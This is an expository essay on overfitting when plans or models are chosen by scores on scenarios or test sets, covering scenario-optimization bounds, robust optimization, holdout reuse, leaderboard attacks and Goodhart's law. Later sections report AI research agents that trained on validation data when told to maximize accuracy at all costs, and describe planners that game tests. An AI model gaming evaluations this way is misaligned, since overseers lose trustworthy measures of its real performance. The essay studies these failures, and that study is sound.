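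If the count could never exceed 28 scenarios in some problem, the older method would have given a bound of 5.97 percent. The bound here is higher, at 6.71 percent, because the count is learned only afterwards. A simple solution to a complicated problem therefore has a slightly weaker guarantee than a solution to a simple problem.

Convexity entered this result through a technical assumption that is mild for convex problems and rarely true of others. Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, removed the assumption, so that the guarantee now covers very general ways of choosing a plan. They define a solution's complexity k as the size of the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same solution alone. With N scenarios, the failure rate is at most 1 − t with confidence 1 − β, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of:

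(β/N) × Σ C(m, k) × t^(m − k) = C(N, k) × t^(N − k), summing over m from k to N − 1

If the town found a rule that passed all 50 of its climates, and three of those climates had shaped the rule, this bound would be about 24 percent at 99 percent confidence. If all 50 had shaped it, the bound would be 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

The method for choosing the plan must also give the same result regardless of the order of the scenarios. When new scenarios are added, it must return the same plan if that plan passes all of them and a different plan if it fails any. Exact optimization with a fixed rule for ties meets these conditions. An evolutionary algorithm may not, because adding a scenario can change the search and lead to a different plan even if the old plan passes the new scenario.

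Without the technical assumption, the extension gives no lower bound on the plan's failure rate, and the exact binomial condition can fail even when the number of shaping scenarios has a known upper limit. In *Scen-Opt*, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) present free software that applies the theory for convex problems and returns a plan with its guarantee. The software can also calculate a lower bound, but it cannot check the necessary assumption for scenarios that nobody has drawn, so the user must judge whether it holds.

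For general non-convex problems, the count is hard to use. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that it may be as large as N, so nobody can say in advance how many scenarios will be enough. Finding the count may also mean removing scenarios one at a time and re-solving a hard problem each time.

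There is an exception when uncertainty only shifts the requirement a plan has to meet. When a power company decides which generators to run tomorrow, uncertain demand sets how much power each hour needs but doesn't change what each schedule produces. A schedule passes every scenario if it meets each hour's highest demand in the sample, so at most 24 scenarios matter. At the same 5 percent and one-in-a-million levels, 1,513 scenarios are enough. This covers every schedule that passes, however good it is and however it was found, because such a schedule can fail later only if demand in some hour exceeds that hour's highest demand in the sample. With real Spanish demand data, Gallo and colleagues found that their shortcut gave only slightly more cautious guarantees than the general theory and took much less computation.

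A low count of scenarios that shaped the plan also doesn't justify a specific claim about how often that plan will fail. Garatti and Campi prove this with a constructed case in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*. Suppose, as a rough version for the town, that 90 percent of futures are dry and 10 percent are wet. Two scenarios always shape the plan if the sample includes at least two dry futures, and only one does if every sampled future is wet. In a sample of 20, the town would see a count of one only if at least 19 scenarios were wet, and its plan would then fail in at least 90 percent of futures.

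This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantee, because such a sample turns up about twice in 10¹⁸ attempts. The guarantee limits how often the procedure produces a false statement across many possible samples. It doesn't justify concluding from a low count that a particular plan is probably safe, and Garatti and Campi prove that nothing can justify this without further information. They also show that a rough prior over the possible counts is enough to draw strong conclusions. Such a prior is much easier to supply than one over all possible climates, but planners who hoped to avoid priors still need one here.

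### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

The guarantees so far concern plans that pass or fail. When planners choose by average cost, the standard defense against overfitting is distributionally robust optimization. An ordinary sample average gives each of 50 scenarios a weight of 1/50. The robust version considers every probability distribution within some distance of these equal weights, finds each plan's highest average cost under any of them, and picks the plan for which that highest cost is lowest.

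Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, measure the distance between two distributions as the least probability, multiplied by how far it moves, that must be shifted to turn one into the other. Turning one five-year drought in the town's ensemble into a six-year drought is a small change by this measure. If the planner makes the radius large enough, the true distribution lies within it with a chosen confidence. The worst-case cost is then an upper limit on the true cost of every plan at once, including the one the search picks.

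A distance of zero gives the ordinary average, and a very large distance makes plans too cautious. The distance needed to guarantee coverage shrinks slowly as scenarios are added if each scenario contains many uncertain numbers. With ten such numbers, halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many scenarios. Thirty years of daily rainfall contains thousands of numbers, so this guarantee would be useless for the town without a much simpler description of the climate.

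Out-of-sample disappointment is the probability that a plan's true expected cost is higher than the planner predicted. A planner could avoid disappointment by predicting absurdly high costs, so the aim is to use just enough pessimism to keep this probability acceptably low.

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) look for the least pessimistic method whose probability of disappointment shrinks at least as fast as e^(−rN) for large samples, whatever the true distribution. The only such method is distributionally robust optimization, with relative entropy (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) as the distance and r as the radius.

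For the town's 50 climates, r = 0.092 makes e^(−rN) equal to 1 percent. When r is small, the method's predicted score is roughly the plan's average minus √(2r) times the spread of its results, or 0.43 times the spread in this case. Suppose a steady rule delivers 90 percent of demand on average with a spread of 2 points, and a volatile rule delivers 92 percent with a spread of 20. Their predicted scores are about 89.1 and 83.4, so the town would choose the steady rule. The correction is about three times the noise in each plan's average score, so it removes most of the advantage that volatile plans gain from selection. The exponential rate is exact only for large samples, and 50 may not be large enough.

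A plan with a more realistic predicted result isn't necessarily a better plan. In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out of Sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) compare the true average results of robust plans with those of sample average approximation (SAA). The robust plan sometimes does better, but this isn't guaranteed. They show that under mild conditions some adjustment to SAA always beats it on a moderate sample, but the adjustment may be an optimistic one that gives extra weight to favorable outcomes.

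Gotoh and colleagues use the example of a shop that buys items for 9, sells them for 10 and throws away what it can't sell. Demand is somewhat above 250 items nine times in ten, and otherwise falls short of 250 by 60 on average. They generated 5,000 histories of 30 past demands and planned an order from each. Ordering by the sample average earned 189 on average, no robust adjustment improved on that, and the best optimistic adjustment earned 193. By direct calculation, the best possible order, 250 items, earns about 191, so the simulated profits are slightly too high, although this should affect both methods alike.

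Optimism helps here because the shop loses more by ordering too little than by ordering too much. A history with a few very low demands leads it to order far too little, and a robust method orders even less.

The improvements are small and shrink with the square of the sample size, so doubling the data cuts them to a quarter. The planner must also work out from the same data whether to be cautious or optimistic. A standard resampling method found the right direction in 49 percent of trials with 15 data points and in 88 percent with 30. Optimistic plans are also more sensitive to errors in the assumed probabilities. Gotoh and colleagues therefore think the main advantage of robust methods is that they are less sensitive to such errors, which matters to a town that doubts its climate model even if the average result doesn't improve.

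### Where the guarantees break

All of these results assume that the scenarios are independent random draws from the distribution the plan will face. The 400 futures in the Colorado River study aren't, because an algorithm picked many of them to differ from one another. A plan that passes in all 400 has been tested under varied conditions, but the formulas in this section can't be used to estimate its failure rate from that result. Climate projections that share a model or an emissions path aren't independent either. If 1,900 scenarios come in groups of ten near-copies, they carry about as much information as 190 independent ones.

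Campi and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities in their method sometimes represent only how much weight the planner gives each possibility. A 5 percent failure rate then means that the plan fails in futures carrying 5 percent of that weight. If the true probability of every event is within 10 percentage points of the assumed one, a guaranteed failure rate of at most 5 percent becomes one of at most 15 percent. Planners under deep uncertainty don't know how large the difference is, so they can allow for it by enlarging the radius in a robust method, but they have to choose the radius by judgment.

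The guarantees also fail if the planner sees the scenarios before deciding what kinds of plan to consider. If the town publishes its 50 climates, a planner could write a rule that recognizes each climate from its first month of rainfall and then follows a schedule prepared for it. The rule would pass all 50 and might do badly in any other climate. If each of the 50 schedules is one of 100 possibilities, the list contains 10¹⁰⁰ rules, and the finite-list formula requires 2,349 scenarios. The count of shaping scenarios would also reveal the problem, because all 50 shaped the rule. But a planner can calculate these numbers only with an accurate account of which plans were possible, and there may be no such account for a very capable planner.

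Held-out scenarios avoid this problem. Passing 277 fresh scenarios without a failure is enough to show that a finished plan fails in at most 5 percent of futures, with one chance in a million of error. That is about a fifth of the 1,366 scenarios that the 34-supplier utility needed in its search set, and the number doesn't depend on how flexible the plan is or how capable the planner is. A plan revised after failing needs new scenarios. Alamo and colleagues give a schedule for repeated checks that keeps the total risk of accepting a bad plan below a fixed level. At the 10 percent failure rate and 99 percent confidence of the earlier table, it requires 52 fresh scenarios at the first check, 98 at the tenth and 144 at the hundredth. Reusing scenarios between checks gives the planner feedback about the test, and their proof doesn't allow it.

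Even freshly drawn scenarios can mislead if the plan changes how likely each scenario is. Suppose a secure water supply attracts new homes, so that a town needs 50 units of water plus half a unit for each unit it has under contract. Scenarios drawn when the town has 60 units under contract show a need for 80. If it signs for 80, new scenarios show a need for 90, and if it signs for 90, they show a need for 95. Repeating this moves the contract toward 100 units. If each contracted unit attracted more than one unit of new demand, no contract would ever be enough.

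Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, study this loop in general. The binomial guarantee holds only for the odds under the plan that was in force when the scenarios were drawn, so the planner has to draw new ones after every change. They prove that repeating this leads to a stable plan if plans affect the odds weakly enough and the number of scenarios grows slowly from round to round. The stable plan is the best choice given the conditions it creates, though a different plan might create better conditions. The method needs no model of how people will react, but the planner must be able to put each plan into effect and observe the response. That is feasible for a website that can change every week, but not for a river basin whose managers rewrite the rules every couple of decades.

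The alternative is to model the reaction and plan for it. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) compares robust plans that allow for such reactions with robust plans that ignore them. In one set of problems, a shop sets prices and stock levels when demand depends on price. In another, a company chooses sites for its facilities when demand depends on distance. Allowing for the reaction reduced the shop's disappointment by up to 65 percent on average and cut the true cost of the company's choices by up to 7 percent. These plans tended to look more expensive on the search set, so a planner comparing search scores would have rejected them. They took 2 to 25 times as long to compute for the shop and 2 to 12 times as long for the company. The model assumes that average demand changes linearly with price or with the choice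 of sites, at rates the planner supplies. The town would therefore need to know how many homes a secure water supply attracts, which it can't learn by simulating more climates.

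## What changes when the planner can learn from the test

Held-out scenarios give an unbiased score only while the planner knows nothing about them. A team that checks one draft plan after another against the same held-out set learns a little from every result, and the set gradually becomes a second search set. How quickly this happens depends on whether the planner sees only each plan's total score, sees the result in each scenario, or has direct access to the scenarios and the simulator.

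### How total scores give away a hidden test

Suppose the town hides 50 test climates from its planner. In each climate, either cutting deliveries early or cutting them late passes, but not both. Each policy passes half the time, and nothing in the rainfall record shows which one a climate needs, so every possible rule has a true pass rate of 50 percent.

The planner can still get an excellent score. It submits hundreds of rules that choose between the two policies based on a meaningless feature of the first month's rainfall, such as whether its digits add up to an odd number. Each rule is effectively a coin toss in each climate, so most pass in about 25. The planner keeps only the rules that passed in more than 25. These passed in about 28 on average, so each is right about any given hidden climate 56 percent of the time. The final rule picks whichever policy most of the remaining rules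 choose. After 500 submissions, about 222 rules remain, and the final rule is right 97 percent of the time.

| Rules submitted | Score of the best single rule | Score of the majority vote | True pass rate of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 80% | 50% |
| 200 | 69% | 88% | 50% |
| 500 | 71% | 97% | 50% |

The best single rule's score is inflated by the ordinary optimizer's curse, which grows slowly. The vote's score climbs much faster because the vote uses all the scores, not just the highest one. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) devised this trick as an attack on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, and proved that with k submissions and n hidden cases, the inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n).

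Analysts can do the same thing by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 variables, with 10,000 records to learn from and 10,000 held out. Every variable was random noise, so no predictor could be right more than half the time on new data. The analyst kept only the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, which looks like careful practice, and combined the 500 strongest. The predictor scored over 63 percent on both sets. Because the two scores nearly matched, comparing them would not have revealed that both were 13 points too high.

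### Giving the planner fewer answers

Dwork and colleagues also show how to limit this overfitting. If a planner receives k yes-or-no answers about the held-out set, it can end up with at most 2ᵏ different plans, one for each possible sequence of answers. The finite-list formula then applies with M = 2ᵏ. Twenty answers allow about a million plans, and ruling out failure rates above 10 percent with 99 percent confidence then takes 185 scenarios. Each further answer requires about seven more scenarios, however clever the planner is. A total score out of 50 can reveal almost six times as much information as a yes-or-no answer.

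Thresholdout is a practical method for limiting what the planner learns about the held-out set. It compares each submitted plan's scores on the search set and the held-out set. If the two are close (within about 4 points in the simulation), the planner gets back only the search-set score, which it already knew. If they differ by more, it gets the held-out score plus random noise. In the simulation, this prevented overfitting to the held-out set.

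The proof behind Thresholdout requires far more data than the simulation used. To answer 100 checks to within 10 points with 99 percent confidence, its formula requires about 1.6 million held-out scenarios, and the guarantee ends at the first check that finds overfitting. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. A planner who can simulate new climates is better off drawing a fresh batch for each check, which takes about 50,000 scenarios in total for the same precision. Thresholdout is more useful where scenarios are scarce, as with historical records, but the user then has to rely on looser settings that work in practice but have no proof.

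The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for contests, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The published score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so the planner learns little from most submissions. With 10,000 submissions instead of 100, the vote can inflate a score up to ten times as much under ordinary scoring, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows by only about a quarter.

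The Ladder has three known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that a contestant with unlimited accounts can use a new one for each submission to get scores the Ladder would otherwise withhold. The planner could do this by running many copies of itself. The same paper calculates that the guarantee needs about a million test cases to keep the error to one percentage point. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that gets past the Ladder through a single account. The attacker submits one model per variable, notes which variable caused the last jump in the published score, then pairs it with each of the others and looks for the next jump. The variables found this way match the hidden answers only by chance, and a model that combines them can badly overfit the test.

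### Why ordinary contests overfit so little

These attacks show what a planner could do, but the evidence on what human researchers actually do is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and tested old and new models on the fresh images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

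The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning to the old test sets had caused the drop. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much weaker model's fell from 85.6 to 73.1. The ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If we divide the drop as we did the town's shortfall, the ensemble part was large and the sampling part was small.

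*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public rankings on Kaggle, which contestants saw throughout a contest, with final rankings on data used only once. It found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores still tend to rise and fall together, though they differ widely in a few contests.

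Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation. Researchers who react only when a result is clearly better than the previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder's rule, so small changes that happen to suit the test set don't influence what they try next.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure what happens when researchers choose training settings directly on the test set, which textbooks forbid. Each search tried 30 random combinations of a few settings. On CIFAR-10, using the test set made no difference in 48 percent of searches, nearly always because the proper method picked the same combination. The average gain from using the test set was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs in 20 of the 24 comparisons reported in the main text, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The finite-list formula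 would predict this for a short list of candidates and a test set with thousands of cases. A planning search that tries 300,000 rules on 50 climates has much more room to overfit.

Commercial competition increases the pressure to score well on a test. On Chatbot Arena, a website, people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before one release. To show that luck alone could help, the researchers entered the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

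That experiment shows only the optimizer's curse, but Singh and colleagues also measured learning from the test. They trained versions of one model on different amounts of Arena conversations. The version with 70 percent Arena conversations in its training mix won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a test built from Arena-style questions, compared with 23.5 percent for the version with none. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Some of the researchers had a stake in the findings because they had entered their own models in the Arena and complained about its rules, but both experiments are simple enough for others to repeat.

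### Results broken down by scenario

A planner that sees which climates a rule passed in learns much faster than one that sees only the total. In the town's example of early and late cuts, it needs 17 submissions. The first rule always cuts early, and its results show which policy each of the 50 climates requires. The other 16 rules reveal the first month's rainfall in each climate, written in hundredths of a millimeter as a 16-digit binary number. Each rule checks a different digit, cutting early if it is 1 and late if it is 0. Since the planner already knows which policy passes in each climate, the result reveals that digit. The eighteenth submission can then use the rainfall to choose the right policy in all 50 climates, unless two that need different policies have the same rainfall. In new climates, it still passes only half the time.

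Feedback often falls between a total and a full breakdown. For example, the Bureau of Reclamation reports its reservoir scores separately for four bands of river flow. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied tests that report several criteria and let users weight them as they like. In the worst case, the number of test cases needed to identify the best score reliably grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it matches the number needed when the planner gets a precise answer to every question. With many criteria, a plan can set a record under some weighting without doing well overall, and every such record reveals something about the hidden cases, whereas with one criterion the planner learns only when a plan beats a single record.

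Allouah and Duchi then attacked four real benchmarks for language models, each with five to ten tasks. They built thousands of random "routers", which send each question to one of two models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the combined router came first on the reused questions in 49 percent of trials when the attacker saw only new records in the total score, and in 95 percent when the attacker saw task-by-task scores for every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on all tasks. None of the routers came first on held-out questions in any trial. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary developers run into the same problem by accident, and the reassuring record of contests with a single score doesn't settle it.

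### When the planner has the whole test

A planner that has the scenarios and the simulator can learn from the test without submitting any plans. It can write a lookup table, a rule that recognizes each known climate and applies a schedule prepared for it. Such a rule is certain to pass. The guarantees for plans that pass every scenario then no longer apply, because they depend on fixing the set of possible plans before anyone sees the scenarios.

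Publishing more scenarios doesn't help. In the example with two policies, each climate adds 17 binary digits to the table, 16 to recognize it and one for the answer. A table for N climates therefore has 17N digits, and at a 10 percent failure rate the finite-list formula requires about 118N + 46 scenarios, which is always more than the N available.

Lookup tables also appear in AI research. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise, a program has to learn by trial and error how to get a weak car up a hill. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues note in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that a program that stores the known best solution will outscore any program that learns. When Fregonara and colleagues let models train directly on the test data, every type of model scored between 98.9 and 100 percent. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some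 publicly released language models, before any fine-tuning, can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving those questions no credit substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a published test can end up in a model's training data.

### Whether better planners overfit more

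Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. Each has a counterpart in the town's problem, and stronger search worsens some more than others.

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score. This is the optimizer's curse, and it grows slowly with the number of plans.
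- **Extremal:** a score that tracks real value among ordinary plans may stop doing so among extreme ones. The town's simulator may be accurate for rules that resemble past practice and badly wrong for rules that wait until the last moment. A better search goes further from past practice.
- **Causal:** the score rewards something that accompanies success without producing it. If well-run towns tend to have full reservoirs in spring, and the score rewards full reservoirs, the planner can raise it by withholding water all winter.
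- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal knows the measure and arranges to do well on it. A contractor who gets paid when the plan passes has a reason to look for rules that the simulator overrates, and a more able contractor will find more of them.

The case that better planners overfit more rests mainly on the extremal and adversarial mechanisms. A weak planner may never find out that the simulator lets cuts take effect overnight, and may be unable to build a lookup table. In a small demonstration, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018, *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*) trained a simulator of a lunar landing game on recorded play, searched for a landing policy in that simulator, and tried the policy in the real game. The policies were neural networks with between 1 and 2,000 hidden units. Performance in the learned simulator kept improving as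 the networks grew, but performance in the real game fell above about 250 units.

However, the experiment varied how complex a plan could be but used the same search method throughout. A more able planner might choose a simpler plan with the same simulator. It could also work out what the test is for. Any planner that can write a rule that depends on hundredths of a millimeter of rain can probably also recognize that the town doesn't want such a rule.

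The other argument for capable planners is that general solutions are often simpler than memorized ones. The rule "cut early in long droughts" takes a few numbers to write down and covers many climates, while a lookup table needs a new entry for each climate. A planner that tries simple plans first, and is good enough to find the general rule, will never try the lookup table.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea with AI agents that do machine-learning research. On eight tasks, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus tried up to several hundred ways of training a model, seeing only each one's score on a hidden validation set. A second agent then got the training data and a summary of the best method in at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words). In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5 percent of the first agent's result or beat it.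 A summary that short holds too little information for the method to have depended much on quirks of the validation set. Scores on separate held-out data confirmed that the agents hadn't overfitted. The agents did as well when told only whether each attempt beat the previous best.

The agents in this experiment had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and let the metric decide. Bertran and colleagues then told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs" and gave them the validation data itself. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out one, often because the agents had trained on the validation data. A second agent working from a short summary couldn't reproduce these gains. The same kind of model overfitted in one setup and not in the other, so ability alone doesn't determine whether a model overfits. But the comparison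 can't show how much each change contributed, because the instructions and the access to validation data changed together, and some tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels.

The tests were also much larger than most planning ensembles, with at least 5,000 validation cases in the main experiment. For the version with yes-or-no feedback, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula gives an upper limit on the error in a score of 2.4 to 4.7 points with 5,000 cases, but 24 to 47 points with 50 climates. A well-meaning planner could overfit to a test that small without noticing.

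I think the disagreement comes down to whether the planner aims to pass the test or to make a good plan. Suppose the best general rule passes in 43 of the town's 50 climates. A planner that wants the town to have water submits that rule and reports 86 percent. A planner that wants to pass adds an exception for each of the seven climates where the rule fails and reports 100 percent. The exceptions almost never apply in new climates, so they inflate the score without making the plan worse. But if the score also penalizes cuts, the second planner can gain by dropping the general rule and making only the cuts that the 50 known climates require. That plan gets the highest score, but the town could run out of water in the first drought that isn't among the 50. Greater ability would help the first planner find a better general rule, but it would help the second fit its plan more closely to the known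 climates.

The manager can't tell from the scores which planners aim only to pass the test. If she picks the highest-scoring plan from several planners, she will tend to choose one from a planner that aims to pass, even if most of them don't. A planner may also fit its plan to the test unintentionally. Whiteson and colleagues note that researchers still get meaningful results from Mountain Car by deliberately ignoring the known solution, but that even well-intentioned researchers may build their knowledge of the test into a design without realizing it.

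### Limits on the search

The most direct remedy is to run the final test on scenarios the planner has never seen. Whiteson and colleagues propose evaluating a program on environments drawn at random from a defined family, as in a helicopter contest where each trial has a different, unknown wind. In their open version, the planner is given the family and can practice on unlimited draws from it. Similarly, the town's manager would publish the climate generator but draw new climates for the final test, so a lookup table of old ones would be useless.

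The planner can still overfit to the generator, which is the ensemble part of the town's shortfall. In a secret version, the planner gets only a fixed set of practice environments, and a trusted third party keeps the generator hidden. This protects better against overfitting, but the generator has to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to compare results, so Whiteson and colleagues consider it practical mainly for one-off contests. Regulators who decide whether to publish stress tests for banks face a similar choice. A third version avoids secrecy by drawing the generator at random from a family of generators. But it requires the evaluator to describe their uncertainty about the climate as probabilities, which people who plan under deep uncertainty are reluctant to do.

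Another remedy is to restrict which plans the planner may consider. Arumugam and colleagues prove that the loss from planning in an imperfect simulator is at most the sum of two terms:

loss ≤ (best plan overall − best allowed plan) + 2 × (largest simulator error on any allowed plan)

The first term uses true values, and the error in the second is the difference between a plan's simulated and true value. Allowing more plans shrinks the first term and can only increase the second, so an intermediate level of restriction is usually best. This pattern appeared with three kinds of restriction: limiting the size of the policy, giving less weight to the distant future, and requiring plans to work even when some actions are random. In small random problems, the best restriction became looser as the simulator learned from more data.

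The manager could apply the equivalent of random actions to the town by requiring rules to pass even if each cut starts up to two weeks early or late. The rule that makes severe cuts at 23.7 percent full passed in three climates because the drought broke just in time, and it would probably fail in them under this requirement. Unlike a check on held-out climates, a restriction can also reduce the harm from errors in the simulator, but only if it excludes the plans that benefit from those errors. A rule that exploits overnight cuts, for example, needs only the four numbers that every rule in the town's list already has, so limiting rules to four numbers would not exclude it.

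Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how hard the planner searches. The planner starts from a trusted source of ordinary plans, such as the rules that experienced water engineers would suggest. It scores them and picks at random from the top 10 percent instead of taking the best, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original source. If one in 1,000 of the engineers' rules would exploit the overnight cuts and leave the town dry, the chance of picking such a rule is at most one in 100. Among a million suggestions, about 1,000 would be such rules, and a planner that took the best suggestion would pick one of them if they scored highest.

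Quantilizing also limits the optimizer's curse. If all the plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the chosen plan's score is too high by about 1.75 standard deviations on average, whether the planner scores a thousand plans or a million. Picking the top-scoring plan instead raises that average error to 3.2 standard deviations for a thousand plans and 4.9 for a million. But by quantilizing, the town gives up most of what a powerful search could find, including rules better than any the engineers would suggest.

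The protection weakens when the planner quantilizes repeatedly. If it picks from the top 10 percent at each of five stages, the limit on how much more likely a harmful combination can become rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100,000. The protection also depends on where the ordinary plans come from. If the planner writes them itself and is trying to pass the test, most of them may already exploit the simulator before any are scored.

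## Experiments with water and energy planning models

The search algorithms that water and power planners use get much less information from a test than a determined attacker would. They receive a plan's scores but can't access the contents of the scenarios or the simulator, and they usually adjust a few dozen numbers at most. Researchers have run these searches on models of lakes, rivers and power grids, then re-scored the winning plans in other futures. Most aimed to compare search methods, so few report how far a plan's score fell on the held-out scenarios. The clearest measurement comes from 14 reservoirs in California, where rules that led to no violations of a flood limit during the search led to violations on 20 days in held-out years.

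### The lake problem and a fixed set of 50 scenarios

In the lake problem, a town profits from activities that pollute a shallow lake. Bartholomew and Kwakkel calculate each year's pollution level X from the level the year before:

X(t+1) = X(t) + a(t) + Y(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − b × X(t)

The town chooses its pollution a, and nature adds Y. Each year the lake flushes out a share b of the pollution in it, and the fraction is the pollution that the sediment returns to the water. With b = 0.42, q = 2 and no new pollution, the lake cleans itself as long as X is below about 0.54. Above that level, the sediment returns more than the lake flushes out, and pollution climbs toward 1.84 even if the town stops polluting.

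A scenario sets five uncertain numbers: b, q, the mean and spread of the natural inflow, and the rate at which the town discounts future income. Even the best possible plan would fail in some scenarios. If b is 0.1 and q is 2, for example, the tipping point is only 0.10, and even the smallest natural inflow in the range carries the lake past it within about fifteen years, whatever the town does.

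Each plan gets a separate robustness score for each of four targets. The lake's average pollution should never pass the tipping point, and the lake should be below that point at least 80 percent of the time. The town's discounted income should reach 0.75, and its releases should change by less than 0.01 from one year to the next in at least 99 percent of years.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel searched for fixed schedules of yearly releases, rules that set each year's release from the current pollution level, and similar rules that the town can apply only once every ten years. They searched for each kind of plan in three ways: in a single reference scenario, in five scenarios one at a time (the reference and four in which the first plans had done badly), and in a fixed set of 50 scenarios together.

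Every search returned a group of plans that strike different compromises between the targets. To compare whole groups, Bartholomew and Kwakkel used hypervolume. A single plan that met the four targets in 60, 50, 40 and 50 percent of scenarios would have a hypervolume of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06. Another plan adds to the total if it beats the rest of the group on some combination of targets. These are the hypervolumes on the 10,000 held-out scenarios, with the number of plans in each group:

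| Search | Fixed schedule | Rule applied every ten years | Rule applied every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference scenario | 0.044 (90 plans) | 0.010 (48) | 0.153 (110) |
| Five scenarios, one at a time | 0.064 (291) | 0.142 (113) | 0.216 (209) |
| 50 scenarios together | 0.058 (7) | 0.122 (6) | 0.190 (22) |

Searching in one scenario worked badly, especially for the ten-year rules. Those rules did very well in the scenario used to find them, with a hypervolume of 0.348, compared with 0.250 for the rules from the 50-scenario search. These hypervolumes are calculated from income and pollution, not from the number of targets met, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.010 in the table. But the ranking reversed completely in the held-out scenarios, as expected if the search had overfitted to a single future.

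The five separate searches have the highest hypervolume in every column, partly because they returned many more plans. When Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the plans from all three methods, every plan from the 50-scenario search remained competitive, meaning that no other plan was at least as good on all four targets and better on one. Only 25 of the 291 fixed schedules from the five separate searches remained competitive. The 50-scenario search needed 15 million simulations of the lake to find its fixed schedules, six times as many as the five separate searches.

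Among the ten-year rules, those from the 50-scenario search met the income target more often in the held-out scenarios than those from the five separate searches, but they were more likely to destroy the lake. Bartholomew and Kwakkel's "likely explanation" is that the particular 50 scenarios biased the search toward exploiting the lake too aggressively.

A search that tests plans on a small set of scenarios could miss rare failures. Suppose that slightly higher pollution raises the town's income but tips the lake in an additional 1 percent of futures. There is a 61 percent chance that 50 independent scenarios include none of those futures, in which case the search would count the extra income but not the damage. The damage would appear in about 100 of the 10,000 held-out scenarios.

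Another explanation involves no overfitting. Four of the five separate searches used scenarios chosen because they were difficult, and Bartholomew and Kwakkel note that these searches produced many cautious plans. Rules from a more typical set of 50 would look aggressive next to them even if their scores on the 50 were accurate. The search over the same 50 scenarios did not have this problem for the other two kinds of plan.

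Comparing the six rules' scores on the original 50 scenarios with their scores on the 10,000 would help decide between these explanations. If the rules protected the lake in 80 percent of the 50 but only 65 percent of the 10,000, overfitting would be the better explanation. The published results give only the scores on the 10,000, so readers can't make this comparison from them.

Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that 50 scenarios seem to be enough for this lake, because the plans found with them remained competitive after re-scoring, though they add that this may not hold elsewhere. However, a plan can still outperform the others after re-scoring while scoring much worse than it did in the search.

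The lake problem may also be too simple a test. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2021), in *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty*, treated each target in each selected scenario as a separate objective, so four targets and five scenarios give 20 objectives in one search. They found the lake problem "ill-suited" to showing the conflict between doing well in one scenario and doing well across many, and called for new benchmark problems.

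### Choosing which scenarios to search

When a search can use only a few scenarios, the choice of scenarios matters. Watson and Kasprzyk (2017) chose theirs from the conditions under which the first plans had failed, and showed that a plan's performance depends on the scenario used to produce it. Eker and Kwakkel object to this way of choosing scenarios because picking a few exact values from a range of bad conditions is subjective, severe scenarios don't represent the variety of possible futures, and one plan may not have the same weaknesses as another.

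For their own method, they compared about 72 million groups of four bad scenarios to find the most varied group. To test whether this search helped, they repeated the whole process with four scenarios chosen at random.

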